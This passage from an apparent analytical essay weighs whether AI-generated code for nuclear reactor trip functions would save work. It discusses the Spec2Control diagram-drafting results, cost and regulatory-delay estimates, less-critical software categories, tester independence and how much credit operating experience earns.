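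ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, has built a tool that drafts such diagrams for ordinary industrial plants. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Spec2Control*, using GPT-5 on 65 sections of written requirements for ten plants, including a refinery and a paper mill. The model lists the blocks, connections and settings in a short text notation, and a conventional program converts the list into a diagram. Judged against reference diagrams reviewed by experts, the tool got 98.6% of the connections for the main control strategies and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. Newer models would probably do better.

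These results are less relevant to a trip function than they look. Koziolek and colleagues did not score "glue logic", such as Boolean expressions and timers, because it can be built in many valid ways. A trip function is almost entirely comparisons, votes and a latch. For some safety features, the library had no convenient block, and the model either built its own logic or left the feature out. It could do the same with R4 if the library's voting block didn't support the changing vote.

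The model also added necessary blocks that the requirements did not mention, much as a control engineer would. In a protection system, someone would have to find each addition and either write a requirement for it or remove it.

The reported time saving of 94% to 96% leaves out the time spent reviewing whether the diagram is right, because both methods need that review. Drawing a diagram by hand takes an estimated 86 to 128 minutes, and correcting the model's draft takes about five. A typical review adds 43 minutes to each, so the total falls from between 128 and 171 minutes to about 48, a saving of 63% to 72%. These times are estimated from the size of the diagrams, not measured, and a nuclear review would take much longer.

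Some platforms might lack a suitable generator. Berard and Kreckel describe earlier work by Dong-Ah Lee and two colleagues, who translated function block diagrams into a hardware description language and used a model checker to test whether a C program was equivalent to the diagrams. That method compares behaviour rather than structure, so it might also work for C written by a language model. For category A, though, an AI-drafted diagram with an accepted generator is clearly easier to justify.

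### What AI would save

One practical objection to both designs is that protection logic is small and engineers already generate its code from diagrams. Writing the C for the flux trip takes almost no work once the diagram exists, so a model that writes C replaces the easiest step and adds work to the checks.

Public cost figures are consistent with this objection but cannot settle it. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes a safety system upgrade in the 2000s that took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, nearly a tenth of a reactor unit's original capital cost. The laboratory says the project left doubts about costs and regulatory approval that still hold back modernisation. In *Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control (I&C) System Modernizations*, EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, expects a first-of-a-kind replacement at a two-unit plant to cost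 more than $80 million and warns of repeated rounds of NRC review. Neither source gives the share spent on programming. The World Nuclear Association lists requirements engineering, staggered licensing and demonstrating verification coverage among the challenges of modernisation, and all of these remain if a model writes the code.

Suppose programming accounts for 5% of an $80 million project and AI eliminates that cost, saving $4 million. If the project has 40 staff who each cost $20,000 a month, a five-month delay while the regulator asks about the model would use up the whole saving.

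The objection is weaker for software that engineers do not draw as diagrams. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software mentions a smart sensor with 16,000 lines of code for its own functions and another 100,000 for network communication. A model could save much more programming time on code like this, but the code is also much harder to specify and prove correct than a vote among four channels.

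AI is likely to save more work in producing evidence than in writing trip code. It can write proofs that a checker accepts or rejects, propose scenarios for the safety analysts, and help build plant simulators. A wrong proof or a poor scenario wastes a few minutes of computing or analyst time. Simulators need more care, because a faulty one can hide a fault in the trip program.

### Starting with less critical software

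A developer could gain experience first with category B and C functions, which come under IEC 62138, such as perhaps an alarm that warns operators when the flux reaches 107%, if the plant's classification allows it. In its 2022 text, the task force lets licensees relax several tool rules for such systems if they can justify it, including those on the regulator's access to the manufacturer's quality records, the validation of tools, and the special justification for using a code generator's output without review. Relaxing the access rule would help considerably, because an AI company's records are hard to obtain.

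The developer still has to analyse the faults the model could introduce, and the licensee has to evaluate what happens if the system fails. The task force also stresses that the lighter rules require less evidence but do not permit lower design standards. American work on non-safety systems has begun to include AI tools. Idaho National Laboratory describes a project that covers a non-safety control platform and the evaluation of an AI tool "to realize software" applications.

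Test equipment is another candidate for early use of AI-generated code because its code does not trip the reactor, but a faulty tester can leave a fault in the protection system undetected, possibly in all the redundant channels. The task force requires the tester's software to be qualified to a level that suits its use. It also forbids the tester from taking its fixed values from the protection computer, since a wrong limit there would then pass the test. If one model writes both the trip program and the tester, it may also misread the requirements in the same way for both. An AI-written tester is therefore easier to justify when the trip code comes from a diagram that engineers drew.

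AI is already common in document work. Operators of nearly all 94 US reactors received offers of AI tools in 2026 and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Patel's *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (2026) describes the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that plants need to search. Sütfeld and Thore estimate that the Nordic plants alone store more than ten million multi-page documents. The US Department of Energy has also demonstrated an AI tool for NRC licensing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*.

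For the flux trip, such a tool might find the old calculation behind the 110% limit. An engineer can check that result by opening the document. If the tool also drafts R1 from the calculation, stricter rules may apply. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's position on tools excludes office software such as word processors, but includes tools that help capture requirements.

Experience from this work could count towards category A, but probably not for much. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme wants tool qualification to take prior use into account, and the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts that operating experience can help qualify development tools. The value of that experience depends on the tool's stability, maturity and configuration management. A model that its maker replaces every few months would do badly on all three, while an archived one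 could do better. The task force generally gives no credit for operating experience in non-safety applications unless very strict conditions are met.

Experience with the checks would be more useful than experience with the model, because a project can keep the same specification format, proof checker and build script when it changes models. The most useful figure to record is the number of faults that passed every check and were found later. If a developer ran 200 category C functions through the toolchain and no such fault was found, it could claim with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of functions leave the toolchain with a fault. That claim would apply to the flux trip only if the trip resembled those functions and any faults in them had already been found in service.
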